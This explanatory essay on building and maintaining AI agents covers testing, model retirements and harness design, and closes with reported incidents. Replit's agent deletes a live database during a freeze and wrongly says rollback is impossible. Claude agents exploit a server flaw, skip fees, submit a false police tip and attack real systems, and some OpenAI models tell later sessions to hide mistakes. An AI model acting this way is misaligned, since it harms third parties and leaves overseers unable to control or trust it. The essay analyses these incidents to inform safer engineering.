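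Some developers already treat agents this way. In *Testing AI Agents*, Zilberfeld (2026) describes an agent that is supposed to write tests before it writes code. Sometimes it writes the code first, and because the finished program works, the fault shows up only in the logs. The agent also sometimes adds code that no test requires, which Zilberfeld detects with a coverage check. A little extra code can be acceptable, so Zilberfeld tracks how often the agent adds it and treats it as a bug only if it happens a lot. Zilberfeld concludes that "our testing practices need to change", although this method resembles quality control in a factory.

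Repeated runs can also show where variation begins. *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation* (2026) describes a company's question-answering agent that researchers ran ten times on each of 739 questions. They compared the runs step by step and found that most of the differences started when the agent planned its search for documents, so the team now has a particular component to work on.

Rabanser and colleagues accept much of this history but explain why the standard methods don't transfer directly to agents. Reliability engineers define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a given time under given conditions. To calculate it, they need to know what counts as a failure, what demands the system will face, and what conditions it will work in. All three are unclear for a general agent. It may reach the right result by skipping an identity check, receive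 requests that no developer imagined, and depend on websites that change without notice.

These difficulties are less severe for an agent with a narrow job. The online shop can decide that an unauthorised refund is a failure, sample its past complaints, and control which systems the agent touches. It still has to define success carefully, as the 24 faulty tasks out of 50 in τ-bench's airline half show. Its 299 successes would also be evidence only about the model, prompt and tools it tested, and changing any of them would weaken that evidence.

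## Changing an agent in service: new models, deleted code and tasks in progress

Even a thoroughly tested agent will need changes, sometimes while customers are using it and sometimes because another company changed something first. Anthropic had to make such changes in 2025 to Research, the Claude feature whose users complained that it missed easily found information. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* explains that a lead agent plans the search and saves the plan outside its context, in case the context grows past 200,000 tokens and the start gets cut off. The lead agent then starts several subagents that search in parallel. When they report back, it either starts more subagents or passes the findings to another agent to add citations.

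Suppose a user asks for the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, and one company is missing from the answer. The lead agent may have left it out of the plan, a subagent may have searched with the wrong words or relied on a poor source, or a tool may have failed. The answer looks the same in each case. Ge and colleagues report that the team could find the causes only after it began recording each step of live runs.

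### Releasing a new version while agents are working

The team then had to release the repair without disrupting searches already under way. Most web requests finish within about a second, and a company can replace the program between them. A research task takes far longer, and a new version of the harness may not be able to continue a task that the old version started. The online shop would have this problem if a refund request was waiting overnight for approval and a release the next morning renamed the refund tool. The saved conversation would then contain a request for a tool that no longer exists.

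Anthropic keeps the old and new versions running side by side and moves the traffic across gradually. In outline, a release of this kind goes as follows:

1. Engineers start the new version next to the old one.
2. They send it a small share of new tasks. Tasks already in progress stay with the version that started them.
3. They compare errors and results, then raise the share or cut it back to zero.
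4. When the new version is receiving all the new tasks, the old one finishes its remaining work and the engineers shut it down.

Web companies have released software gradually for years, but the old version of an agent has to keep running, faults included, until its longest task ends. That could take weeks for the long-running sales agents that Salesforce is piloting. If the shop's agent has been overpaying customers, the shop has to stop the old conversations instead of letting them finish, or put the correction in the payment function that both versions call.

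Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service the company later built for long tasks. Like Horthy's design, the service stores each task's log outside the harness. A newer version of the harness could take over a task from the log, provided it can still read the old format.

### Models with a shutdown date

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by D. Sculley and colleagues at Google, described a wider difficulty: "changing anything changes everything". A trained model mixes its inputs together, so changing one can alter the influence of all the others, and engineers can't improve one part in isolation. An agent's instructions, tool descriptions and history all enter the same model, which is how two sentences about length could make Claude Code worse at programming.

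Sculley's colleagues trained their own models and could decide when to replace them. Most developers of agents rent a model, and the owner decides. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and the equivalent schedule from OpenAI include these dates:

| Model | Notice given | Shutdown | Days' notice | Suggested replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 14 April 2026 | 15 June 2026 | 62 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
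| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 September 2026 | 30 November 2026 | 61 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 23 November 2026 | 22 January 2027 | 60 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| GPT-5 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 183 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
| GPT-4o | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 92 | GPT-6 Luna |

Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, but gave only three months for GPT-4o.

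Once a provider shuts down a model, every request for it fails. Anthropic shut down Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, which it had used when it built Research, on 15 June 2026. A shutdown also affects people who have never dealt with the provider. Make, a service for automating office tasks, warned its customers in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that any step using either model would fail the next time it ran.

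Many developers replace a retired model only after it has shut down. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched public code on GitHub for changes that moved a program off a retired model, and matched 3,933 of them to models or services that had shut down. After correcting for false matches, Kim estimates that developers made 82% of the changes after the shutdown date. Popular projects were no better prepared than obscure ones. Projects that went through two or more retirements were late just as often the second time, although they reacted faster.

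Kim's summary goes too far in assuming that a late change means the application had already started failing. Two people read a sample of the changes and classed only 40% of the late ones as repairs to something in production. Another 45% were planned changes that mentioned no breakage, and 14% were updates to lists of models. Some of the programs were probably not in active use.

Longer notice seems to help developers switch on time. They were late in 89% of moves away from Anthropic's models, for which they had 60 to 114 days' notice, but in only 13% of moves away from OpenAI's Assistants API, for which they had a year. The Assistants API was a ready-made service for building agents, so leaving it meant rewriting code, which may also have encouraged developers to plan.

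The code changes are small. The median change touched two files and added six lines in programs that only send a prompt, and touched five files and added 63 lines in programs with tools or agents. Most of the effort in a careful migration therefore goes into checking whether the agent still works, and few developers seem to have done this. Only 4.5% of their messages mention an evaluation or a regression test, and 11% of the changes added a line related to one.

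### A replacement that works differently

An error message at least alerts the team to a problem, unless the program hides it. In about 8% of the genuine migrations that Kim's readers checked, the program had turned the error into an apology, an empty result or other normal-looking output. For example, one program for identifying dog breeds returned "Golden Retriever" every time.

A replacement model can also accept the request but carry it out slightly differently. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) tested how well successive commercial models follow instructions. On the latest migration, the score fell by 3.9 percentage points under strict scoring and 0.04 under loose scoring. Strict scoring of this kind typically judges the reply exactly as written, while loose scoring allows small differences such as an extra opening line. A person would hardly notice that line, but a harness that expects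 the reply to start with a structured request might reject the whole reply.

Changing models can also remove settings that an agent depends on. Anthropic's newer models accept only the default temperature, and the version of its API dated 21 October 2026 removes the setting. A developer who had set it to zero to make an agent more repeatable now gets an error. Anthropic describes Claude Opus 5 as a drop-in upgrade for Opus 4.8, but lists two changes that can break working code. The new model also does not support Anthropic's own tool for retrieving web pages.

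Companies that migrate regularly have turned the job into a routine. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) comes from a company with more than a dozen products that use language models. A retirement forces it to migrate about once every 12 months, and each time it has to find a replacement for every affected product. The software company Tursio reports a before-and-after figure in *Prompt Migration* (2025). Its first migration took a couple of months. It then adopted this procedure:

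1. Run a set of test tasks on the new model and note which fail.
2. Rewrite the prompts for those tasks, using a guide to the new model.
3. Repeat until every test passes.
4. Run the regression tests on the existing workload. If any fail, add them to the test set and start again.

With this procedure, a migration takes a couple of weeks. The comparison is rough because the engineers had also gained experience. Passing every test once is weak evidence when results vary between runs. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* cites measurements on open-weight models (those whose files anyone can download) in which testing each item once missed 42% of the items that had reliably changed.

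Ordinary applications also depend on services that other companies change or close. But a programmer can usually keep using an old version of a software library for years, at some risk, while a rented model stops working when its provider shuts it down. A team that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can keep using it and avoid forced migrations, but it has to operate the model itself and gives up whatever newer models do better.

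### When a connected service changes

Many agents reach outside services through Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, which are programs that offer tools to a model using a common standard. For *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined the version histories of 515 MCP servers. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and withdrawn another 22.1%. The researchers also checked a separate group of hosted servers every week for three months, and the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0%.

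A conventional program sends the same fields each time it calls a service, so it breaks if the service renames one, but rewording the documentation doesn't affect it. An agent receives the service's tool description with each task, so it may adapt to a renamed field without any change to its code, but new wording can change what it does.

To measure the effect, Liu and colleagues had a model rewrite 123 servers, imitating the kinds of changes human developers had made. In one example, a tool that searches for train tickets gains a field for the minimum price and a longer explanation of how to name a station. Twelve models then attempted 201 tasks with the old and new servers. Performance fell by 13.7% for GPT-5.4 and 14.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Adding or modifying tools reduced performance a lot, while removing redundant tools barely affected it.

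The harm from added tools is the most surprising result for a software engineer. Adding a function to a service is normally the safest change, because existing programs don't call it. But a model given a new tool may call it. The benchmark simulated these changes, so the percentages don't measure how much performance an agent would lose in a typical month.

The shop can protect its agent from changes in the service with an adapter, a common type of integration code. The adapter gives the model a fixed list of tools, with descriptions the shop wrote, and translates each request into the format the service currently requires. If the payment company renames a field, a programmer updates the adapter and the model's tools stay the same. However, the agent can no longer adapt to changes by itself or use new features as soon as they appear.

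### The argument for deleting the harness

Some old code and instructions make an agent worse if a team keeps them when it changes models. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Claude Opus 5 is better than earlier models at checking its own work, and developers should drop their old instructions to verify its work, because they make it check too much.

People who build agents often connect this with "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. Sutton argued that AI researchers had repeatedly built human knowledge into their programs, and that general methods that could use more computation had repeatedly overtaken those programs. In chess, for instance, massive search beat programs built around human understanding of the game. On this analogy, code that tells a model how to divide up a task is human knowledge that a better model will make useless.

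*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) offers a version of this as a hypothesis: a specialised harness outperforms a basic coding harness when the model is weaker, but a stronger model tends to close the gap. A likely reason is the stronger model's training in planning, tool use and error recovery, which Guo and colleagues described.

Some harnesses are consistent with Sutton's lesson, however. Anthropic found that its Research system, with Opus 4 leading Sonnet 4 subagents, outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2% on an internal evaluation. On a public test of finding obscure information, the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variation in performance. The subagents are useful largely because they let the system use more computation on a question, which is what Sutton recommends. They also make the system expensive, because it uses about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary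 chat.

### What Anthropic removed from a coding harness

A March 2026 post from Anthropic gives a detailed account of a harness shrinking as models improved. It is also the source of the comparison between the $9 broken video game and the $200 working one. The harness had one agent to plan an application, one to write it and one to test it. Its engineer reconsidered each part as new models arrived:

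| Part | Purpose | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Context resets, which pass the work to a fresh agent with a written handover | Claude Sonnet 4.5 hurried to finish as its context filled up | Dropped with Opus 4.5, which largely stopped doing this |
| Sprints, which limit the writing agent to one feature at a time | Opus 4.5 lost coherence on large jobs | Dropped with Opus 4.6 |
| Testing agent | Finds faults by using the application | Kept, but it now starts after the whole build instead of after each sprint |
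| Planning agent | Turns a short request into a full specification | Kept, because without it the application had fewer features |

The engineer first cut the harness back radically, but the results got worse and it was hard to tell which missing part was responsible. Removing one part at a time worked better, as it later did with Claude Code's prompt.

The smaller harness then built a music production program in about four hours for $124. The writing agent worked coherently for more than two hours without sprints. The run was shorter and cheaper than the one for the video game maker, but it involved a different application and a newer model, so the figures don't measure the effect of removing the sprints. The testing agent was still useful, since it found that the button for recording sound switched on and off without recording anything.

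### Vercel's agent with two tools

The web-hosting company Vercel reported a larger cut. Its internal agent, d0, answers employees' questions about company data by writing database queries. The first version had 17 tools, including ones for finding related tables, planning a query and checking its syntax. Qu's *We Removed 80% of Our Agent's Tools* explains that the developers had expected the model to get lost in the data or invent table names. They had to add a patch for each unusual case and readjust the restrictions for each new model.

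They replaced nearly all of this with a tool that runs commands in a sandbox, where the model can read the files that describe the company's data. They kept the tool that runs the finished query. Vercel compared the two versions on five questions:

| | 17 tools | 2 tools |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Average time | 274.8 seconds | 77.4 seconds |
| Average tokens | About 102,000 | About 61,000 |
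| Average steps | About 12 | About 7 |

The test had only five questions, so the rise in success from 80% to 100% is a difference of one question. The figures also don't quite fit together, because Vercel says the old version took 100 steps on its worst question, which alone would bring the average to at least 20. ZenML's *Simplifying Text-to-SQL Agents by Removing 80% of Tools* (2025) suggests that a better model may explain part of the gain. But the sample code for both versions names Claude Opus 4.5, so the test probably compared two harnesses with the same model. The test is decent evidence that the old tools had become a hindrance, though it is a poor measure of either version's accuracy.

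Braintrust, which sells evaluation software, gave agents questions about a collection of software bug reports and proposed code changes (Goyal, 2026, *Testing if "bash is all you need"*). An agent that queried a database got every answer right, at a cost of $0.51. One that had only the command line got 52.7% right and cost $3.34. The gap narrowed after Braintrust and Vercel repaired slow commands and five faulty questions. An agent with both tools then scored 100% consistently because it checked its database results against the files, but it used about twice as many tokens as the database agent. Vercel's final design also has both tools. The result doesn't support giving an agent only a command line.

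Vercel also concedes that the simple design works because its data files are clear and consistently named. Anthropic's experience with its own company data seems to support this. According to the CS145 course notes *Claude's Agentic Stack*, a model alone answered 21% of questions correctly, and 95% once it had agreed definitions, directions to the right documents, and checks. Even with a better model, somebody would still have to write down which definition of "revenue" the finance department uses.

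### Does the harness matter less as models improve?

*Beyond the Model* (2026) compared OpenCode with the tiny mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified, using the same models in both. OpenCode's lead shrank from about 6 percentage points with Qwen3-Max to 2.67 with the newer Qwen3.7-Max. In another series of models, the lead did not shrink steadily.

Older results collected by Guo and colleagues show a similar narrowing. Depending on the harness, GPT-4o solved between 23.2% and 38.8% of the problems, a spread of 15.6 points, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 solved between 73.2% and 77.6%, a spread of 4.4 points. But stronger models leave fewer failures for a harness to prevent. GPT-4o failed about a fifth less often with the best harness than with the worst, and Claude about a sixth less often. By that measure the harness had lost little of its value, although the Claude figures mix two models and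 come from different developers' own tests.

These are also coding tests, and developers have trained models most heavily on coding. They measure only whether the model finishes the task, but much of a harness serves another purpose.

### What a better model can't replace

Vercel deleted tools that did some of the model's thinking, but it kept the controls on what the model can reach. ZenML's *Building and Operating Production AI Agents at Scale* reports that d0 still checks the permissions of the person asking before choosing which data to use. Vercel describes d0's database access as read-only. The agent runs its commands in a sandbox and still needs its connection to Slack, where employees ask their questions. One person was able to build d0 in a few weeks of part-time work, largely because Vercel's platform already supplied components like these.

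A better model still needs this code, because the code controls access and keeps records rather than helping the model think. Even an excellent new employee needs a login, and the company still wants a record of what the employee paid out. A better model also still needs integration code. "Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems", the 2015 Google paper, estimated that a mature system might be at most 5% machine learning code and at least 95% "glue code" that connects it to everything else.

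Total size is not falling either. Codex grew by 80% in one quarter of 2026, while its models were improving. Notion, which makes software for shared documents, rebuilt its agent system four or five times between 2022 and 2026, according to ZenML. The rebuilt system has more than 100 tools, which it shows to the model progressively instead of all at once. Anthropic's engineer expects the range of useful harness designs to shift rather than shrink as models improve. Better models can take on larger jobs, which need new supporting code. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) says that any task too long for the model's context will need some harness, however good the model is.

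Better models may call for stronger controls. In the first design of Anthropic's hosted service, the code Claude wrote ran in the same container as the passwords for outside services. An attacker who planted instructions in a document could try to make Claude read the passwords. Anthropic could have limited what each password allowed, but it thought this relied on a guess about how little Claude could do with limited access, and Claude was getting more capable. Instead, it moved the passwords to a vault outside the sandbox where the code runs. A separate program fetches them and calls the outside services, so neither the model nor the harness handles them.

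### What to build to last

A team can sort its code by asking whether each part exists because of the business or because of a weakness in the current model. For the online shop, the answers might look like this:

| Part of the refund agent | Expected life | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Refund limit, approval rules and customer logins | Long | They protect the shop's money whichever model it uses |
| Log of each run and record of unfinished tasks | Long | Staff need them to find faults and to continue work after an update |
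| Adapter for the payment system | Long, with repairs | The payment company will change its interface from time to time |
| Written refund policy | Long | A better model still can't guess what the shop has decided |
| Past complaints with the correct outcomes | Long | The shop needs them to test every replacement model |
| Agent loop | Medium | The shop can replace it if the log and the tools stay outside it |
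| Reminders to double-check, and prompt wording that suits one model | Until the next model | The next model may not need them and may do worse with them |
| Code that divides the job into small steps | Until a test shows otherwise | It may make up for a weakness, or it may keep the context short |

Anthropic designed its hosted service along these lines. The log, the harness and the sandbox are separate, so engineers can replace one without rebuilding the others. The separation also cut the typical delay before the first output by about 60%, because a task no longer waits for a sandbox it may never use.

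Temporary code is easier to delete if its author notes which model it was for and which failure it prevented. When the team next changes models, it can run its test tasks with and without that code to see whether it still helps. Without the note, an engineer who finds an odd instruction two years later can't tell whether it still prevents a failure, and will probably leave it in.

The test tasks also need to outlast the provider's products. OpenAI scheduled its evaluation service to close on 30 November 2026, eleven days before the shutdown of GPT-5. A team that kept its tests only on that service had to move them before it could use them to check GPT-5's replacement.

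## Agents that took actions nobody programmed

Agents from Anthropic and the software company Replit have taken actions that no programmer at either company had written code for. In July 2025, a Replit customer gave the company's coding agent written limits, but the agent deleted his live database anyway. A year later, during tests and internal use, Anthropic's agents submitted forms on real websites and obtained restricted data. Controls on what an agent may do can outlast any particular model, but only if code enforces them.

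### Replit's agent and the live database

Replit's customers describe the program they want, and an agent writes it. Jason Lemkin, an investor in business software companies, spent nine days having the agent build a web application for a database of business contacts, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. Replit hosted both the application and the database.

Lemkin had told the agent to freeze the code, which means making no changes until the freeze ends. SFist (2025) reports that the agent also had instructions to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". During the freeze, without asking him, the agent ran a function that wiped the database.

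When Lemkin questioned the agent, its replies read like a confession. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* quotes the phrase "a catastrophic error in judgment". The agent also rated the damage at 95 out of 100 and wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking", according to Tom's Hardware. These replies are poor evidence of what caused the deletion. A model asked to explain an earlier step writes something plausible based on the text in its context, which may not include the real cause. An engineer would learn more from the log of commands and the agent's access rights.

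The agent was also wrong about the damage. It told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback, which restores an earlier state, was impossible. He later posted that the rollback had worked. Fortune (2025) reports that he suspected the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options. According to Replit's documentation, quoted in The Stack, rollbacks covered database changes.

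Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded two days after Lemkin's first posts. In a message that LatestLY reproduces, he wrote that an agent "in development deleted data from the production database" and that this "should never be possible". The production database is the live one, with the real records. An agent building a program needs a database to experiment on but rarely needs the live one, and software teams have long kept the two separate.

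Replit began separating them automatically that weekend. It also improved its rollback system and developed a planning-only mode that lets users discuss changes with the agent without risking live code. Masad offered Lemkin a refund.

Lemkin had asked for a code freeze and a chance to review changes, both standard controls in software engineering. But the agent received them only as text, so they depended on the model complying. In Böckeler's terms they were guides, and no code stopped the agent when it ignored them. Keeping the live records in a separate database that the agent could not reach would have protected them whatever the model did.

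The public accounts rely heavily on posts by Lemkin and Masad. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of such cases, describes the agent as having "reportedly" deleted the data. But Masad's message confirms that an agent doing development work could delete live data, which is the most important fact for an engineer.

### Claude on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of conduct. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms it should not have, reached data that required an access token or a fee, and got around limits in its own tool for reading web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

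The tasks were mostly mundane. *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a summary on a Korean programmers' forum, lists web searches, scientific analysis, form filling and data collection. In one case, a model doing a scientific analysis could not reach a tool it needed on a university's website. It found a flaw in the university's server and ran commands there. In another, a model helping an Anthropic researcher with statistics queried a state agency's database without paying the required fee.

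Anthropic calls most of this "persistence", which it defines as Claude working around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given. A person doing the same analysis might have emailed the university and waited for a reply.

The best-known case, a false tip to the police, doesn't fit that description well, because no restriction blocked the model. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, had the job of inventing example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. It reached a page about an unsolved murder that had a form for tips from the public. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the submission, in which the model claimed to have seen "someone matching the description" near the scene, though the page contained no description of the killer. The model left the name and contact fields empty.

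Bot Mutiny reports that the model's instructions ruled out logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving personal data and making destructive submissions, but did not rule out filling in and sending a form. The police received a false statement, though Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone. Anthropic says further analysis may change its view.

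The model submitted the tip on 18 July 2026. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days later, and the police first heard about it on 7 October (8 October, according to Anthropic), according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip* (2026). The police then found the tip in the website's records. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the site had marked it as spam and never forwarded it to them. The department called the delay "unacceptable".

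*Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Anthropic's agents also filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the State Department, which processed none of them.

### What an engineer would call the faults

An engineer reviewing these incidents could describe most of what went wrong without mentioning language models:

| Fault | Replit's agent | Claude and the police form |
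|---|---|---|
| Test and live systems not separated | An agent doing development work could change live data | A test ran on real websites |
| Excessive permissions | The agent could delete the whole database during a freeze | An agent visiting random pages could submit forms |
| No enforced confirmation | The agent had an instruction to show changes first, but could go ahead without doing so | The form went out without a person approving it |
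| Late detection | No: Lemkin found the deletion himself and posted about it | Yes: Anthropic took 72 days |

Most of the remedies were also ordinary. Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour. It took some public evaluations offline or stopped running them, and began moving its internal agents onto centrally managed computers with stronger containment. A company would do much the same after discovering that a test program had been emailing real customers.

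Anthropic also built tools that, in its own tests, blocked every case in the report. Blocking cases the developers already knew about is a sensible minimum, but it is weak evidence that the tools would block a new kind of workaround.

Of the remedies, only changing the model's training has no close equivalent in conventional engineering. Anthropic is also doing this, but Bot Mutiny reports that the company doesn't consider it sufficient by itself, at least in the short term. According to the Korean summary, Anthropic thinks it could probably have avoided some of the failures by stating which websites and actions each task allowed. But it expects users to give agents ambiguous tasks every day, so it doesn't want to rely on clear instructions alone.

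Anthropic was late to detect other incidents too. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which models gained access to other organisations' systems during security exercises. The models were told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what an agent did, but it missed the fourth, from January, until August. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other cases as serious.

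Keeping a log is therefore only part of monitoring. Anthropic had a record of the January incident for months before anyone looked at it.

### What the engineering diagnosis leaves out

Critics of the application view can accept that diagnosis and still argue that it is incomplete. When a conventional program fails, it is executing what somebody wrote, even if the programmer never foresaw the result. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital failed to install new software on one of its eight servers, and an old, unused function there started sending orders that lost the firm about $440 million in 45 minutes. Nobody intended those orders, but engineers could later find the lines of code that produced them.

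The case of the university's server is different because the harness contained no instruction to look for a flaw in it. The model had a goal and some general tools, and it worked out its own approach. A developer could have spent weeks listing the ways a science assistant might fail without thinking of this one. OpenAI has also disclosed cases from training and evaluation in which models uploaded files to public websites without asking, or told later sessions to conceal mistakes, as Caimito Agile Life recounts. OpenAI says these examples do not establish how often such things happen.

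Engineers can't list the failures of ordinary software in advance, and Knight Capital had not listed its own. Agents differ from ordinary programs in how they respond to obstacles. A program that receives an error usually stops or repeats the request a few times. A model may look for another way to finish the job, so an agent's solution can exploit a weakness that an ordinary program would never touch.

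Testing is also difficult because an agent may take an unwanted route only occasionally. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines an exercise run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model took actions beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. If the true rate is about 21%, a team that ran the exercise five times would have a 31% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

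The institute had given the model internet access on purpose, as was standard in its security tests at the time. The model had more access than the exercise needed, and in some runs it used that access in ways the testers had not allowed.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the summer's security incidents to both a failure of operational security and two problems of alignment, meaning how well a model's behavior matches what its developers intend. The alignment problems were motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

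Anthropic tested whether the models had simply believed they were in a simulation. It edited one transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real and let Claude Mythos 5 continue. Anthropic reports that the model acknowledged real harm was now more likely but still took offensive actions. This is evidence that the misleading setup alone does not explain the incidents. However, the task was to carry out a cyberattack, and the models ran without the safeguards of released products. Anthropic thinks such conduct is unlikely in ordinary use. In some cases the models tried to stop the task, and they never tried to hide what they had done.

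Schwab argues that when people describe a model as escaping or disobeying, they stop examining the system a company built and start to see a failure to enforce authorisation as a flaw in the model's character. That warning is fair, especially about Replit's agent and its "panic". But access rights alone can't explain Anthropic's edited transcript, because the company changed the information given to the model and looked at what the model did next.

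### Limiting what an agent can do, whatever it tries

Security engineers have long dealt with behaviour they can't predict by limiting what a program can access. In a 1975 paper, the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege, under which every program and user should have only the access needed for the job. The engineer doesn't need a list of everything a program might do wrong, because a program that can't reach the payroll can't alter it, however it misbehaves.

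This principle also applies to unpredictable programs. Web browsers run code from strangers' websites and keep it away from the user's files, even though nobody can predict what it will do. Security engineers also plan for human attackers, who are at least as inventive as a language model. So being unable to list an agent's possible actions doesn't rule out conventional engineering.

Saltzer and Schroeder also recommended that systems refuse access by default and grant it only where somebody has decided to. The instructions for the web-page test instead listed five kinds of forbidden action and left everything else open, including the police form. A harness that let the agent read pages but blocked every submission would have stopped the tip, even if none of its developers had thought about police websites.

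For the online shop, least privilege means deciding how much damage the shop can accept. The $100 limit on automatic refunds prevents a single large mistake, but an agent could still pay out 500 refunds of $99 each, for a total of $49,500. A daily cap in the payment function would limit these losses to $2,000 a day. The engineer can set that cap without predicting whether a clever customer, a badly worded policy or a new model would cause them.

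Controls of this kind are already common in open-source agents, although they often cover only some of an agent's routes. They can also be misconfigured. When Anthropic checked its recent internal evaluations, it found no case in which a model had broken through its sandbox to reach outside resources, but it did find that models had used configuration mistakes. None of these led to a break-in elsewhere. Small mistakes in the controls matter more for an agent than for an ordinary program, because a model that tries one approach after another is more likely to find them.

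Least privilege is harder to apply when the job itself requires a risky permission. An agent whose job is to fill in forms has to be able to submit them. The harness can restrict it to certain websites, but the agent can still submit a form containing invented statements. Similarly, the shop's agent can stay below every limit and still refund the wrong customers. A person could approve each action, but at some point checking the agent takes as long as doing the work.

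Controlling an agent is also difficult when it uses other people's systems. The state agency's own control had failed, since its server answered the model's query without enforcing the fee. Anthropic could block its agent from the whole website, or let it in and rely on the model to comply with the fee. It is hard to write a harness rule that limits an agent to what the owner meant to offer, though most people would understand that a fee applies to them even if it isn't enforced.

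Turning off the internet solves this for an evaluation, which can use copies of websites, but an agent booking a customer's flight needs internet access. Permissions limit how much harm that agent can do, and the model's judgment determines what it does within those limits. Employers similarly restrict who can sign cheques, but they also have to hire people who won't misuse the access their work requires.

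### Who can stop an agent after its builder has moved on

Somebody has to maintain these limits. In Caimito Agile Life's *From AI Experiment to a Dependable Business Service* (2026), Schwab gives an imaginary example of how nobody may be given that job. An employee at a small wholesaler gets an AI assistant to turn customers' emails into draft orders. She checks the drafts, and the assistant saves her time. Colleagues start using it, stop preparing orders the old way, and come to expect the drafts every morning. Schwab writes that "nobody decides that she now operates a business service."

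Schwab compares several products that run agents on the provider's computers, so the work continues after the user switches off her own. Their controls differ a good deal, according to the companies' documentation. Meta says that its Muse agent needs approval before it publishes, sends or spends anything. With Grok Bot, a user's agents all share the same files and browser logins, and only the most expensive account type includes network controls, a record of actions and enforced approval rules. A small company with a cheaper account could therefore have an agent acting on its behalf every day without a record of what the agent did.

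If the assistant uses the employee's login, it stops when the company closes her account after she leaves, and the morning's orders don't appear. If it has its own access key, it keeps running with nobody reading the drafts. The company can avoid both problems by giving the agent its own account, with only the access it needs, and making a named person responsible for it. Lemkin's freeze relied on the agent following an instruction to stop. The person responsible also needs a way to stop the agent that doesn't involve the model, such as cancelling its access key.

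Monitoring also has to alert someone with the authority to act. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic deployed a classifier, a model that sorts actions into categories, to detect agents probing or trying to escape a test environment. When the classifier flags an action, the harness blocks that action, ends the task and alerts a human. This is much faster than searching old transcripts, but at the wholesaler the alert might go to an employee who left in March.

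The people an agent affects are usually in a worse position than its owner. The Philadelphia police received an anonymous tip and had no reason to connect it with Anthropic, so they learned its source only because Anthropic told them. Stan reports that US officials have since said AI companies must notify affected parties and fix security incidents involving their models. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, which works on AI oversight, welcomed Anthropic's disclosure but told TechCrunch that it showed the need for independent verification.

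Responsibility is easiest to assign when one company controls the whole system. Replit ran both the agent and the database, and Masad did not blame Lemkin for trusting a freeze that no code enforced. It is harder when a business adapts another company's agent, because the provider can change the model and the loop, while the business decides which accounts the agent can use and how much it can spend. If the online shop's agent starts paying out refunds overnight, Anthropic or OpenAI may be able to explain why the model did so, but someone at the shop has to be able to stop the payments.
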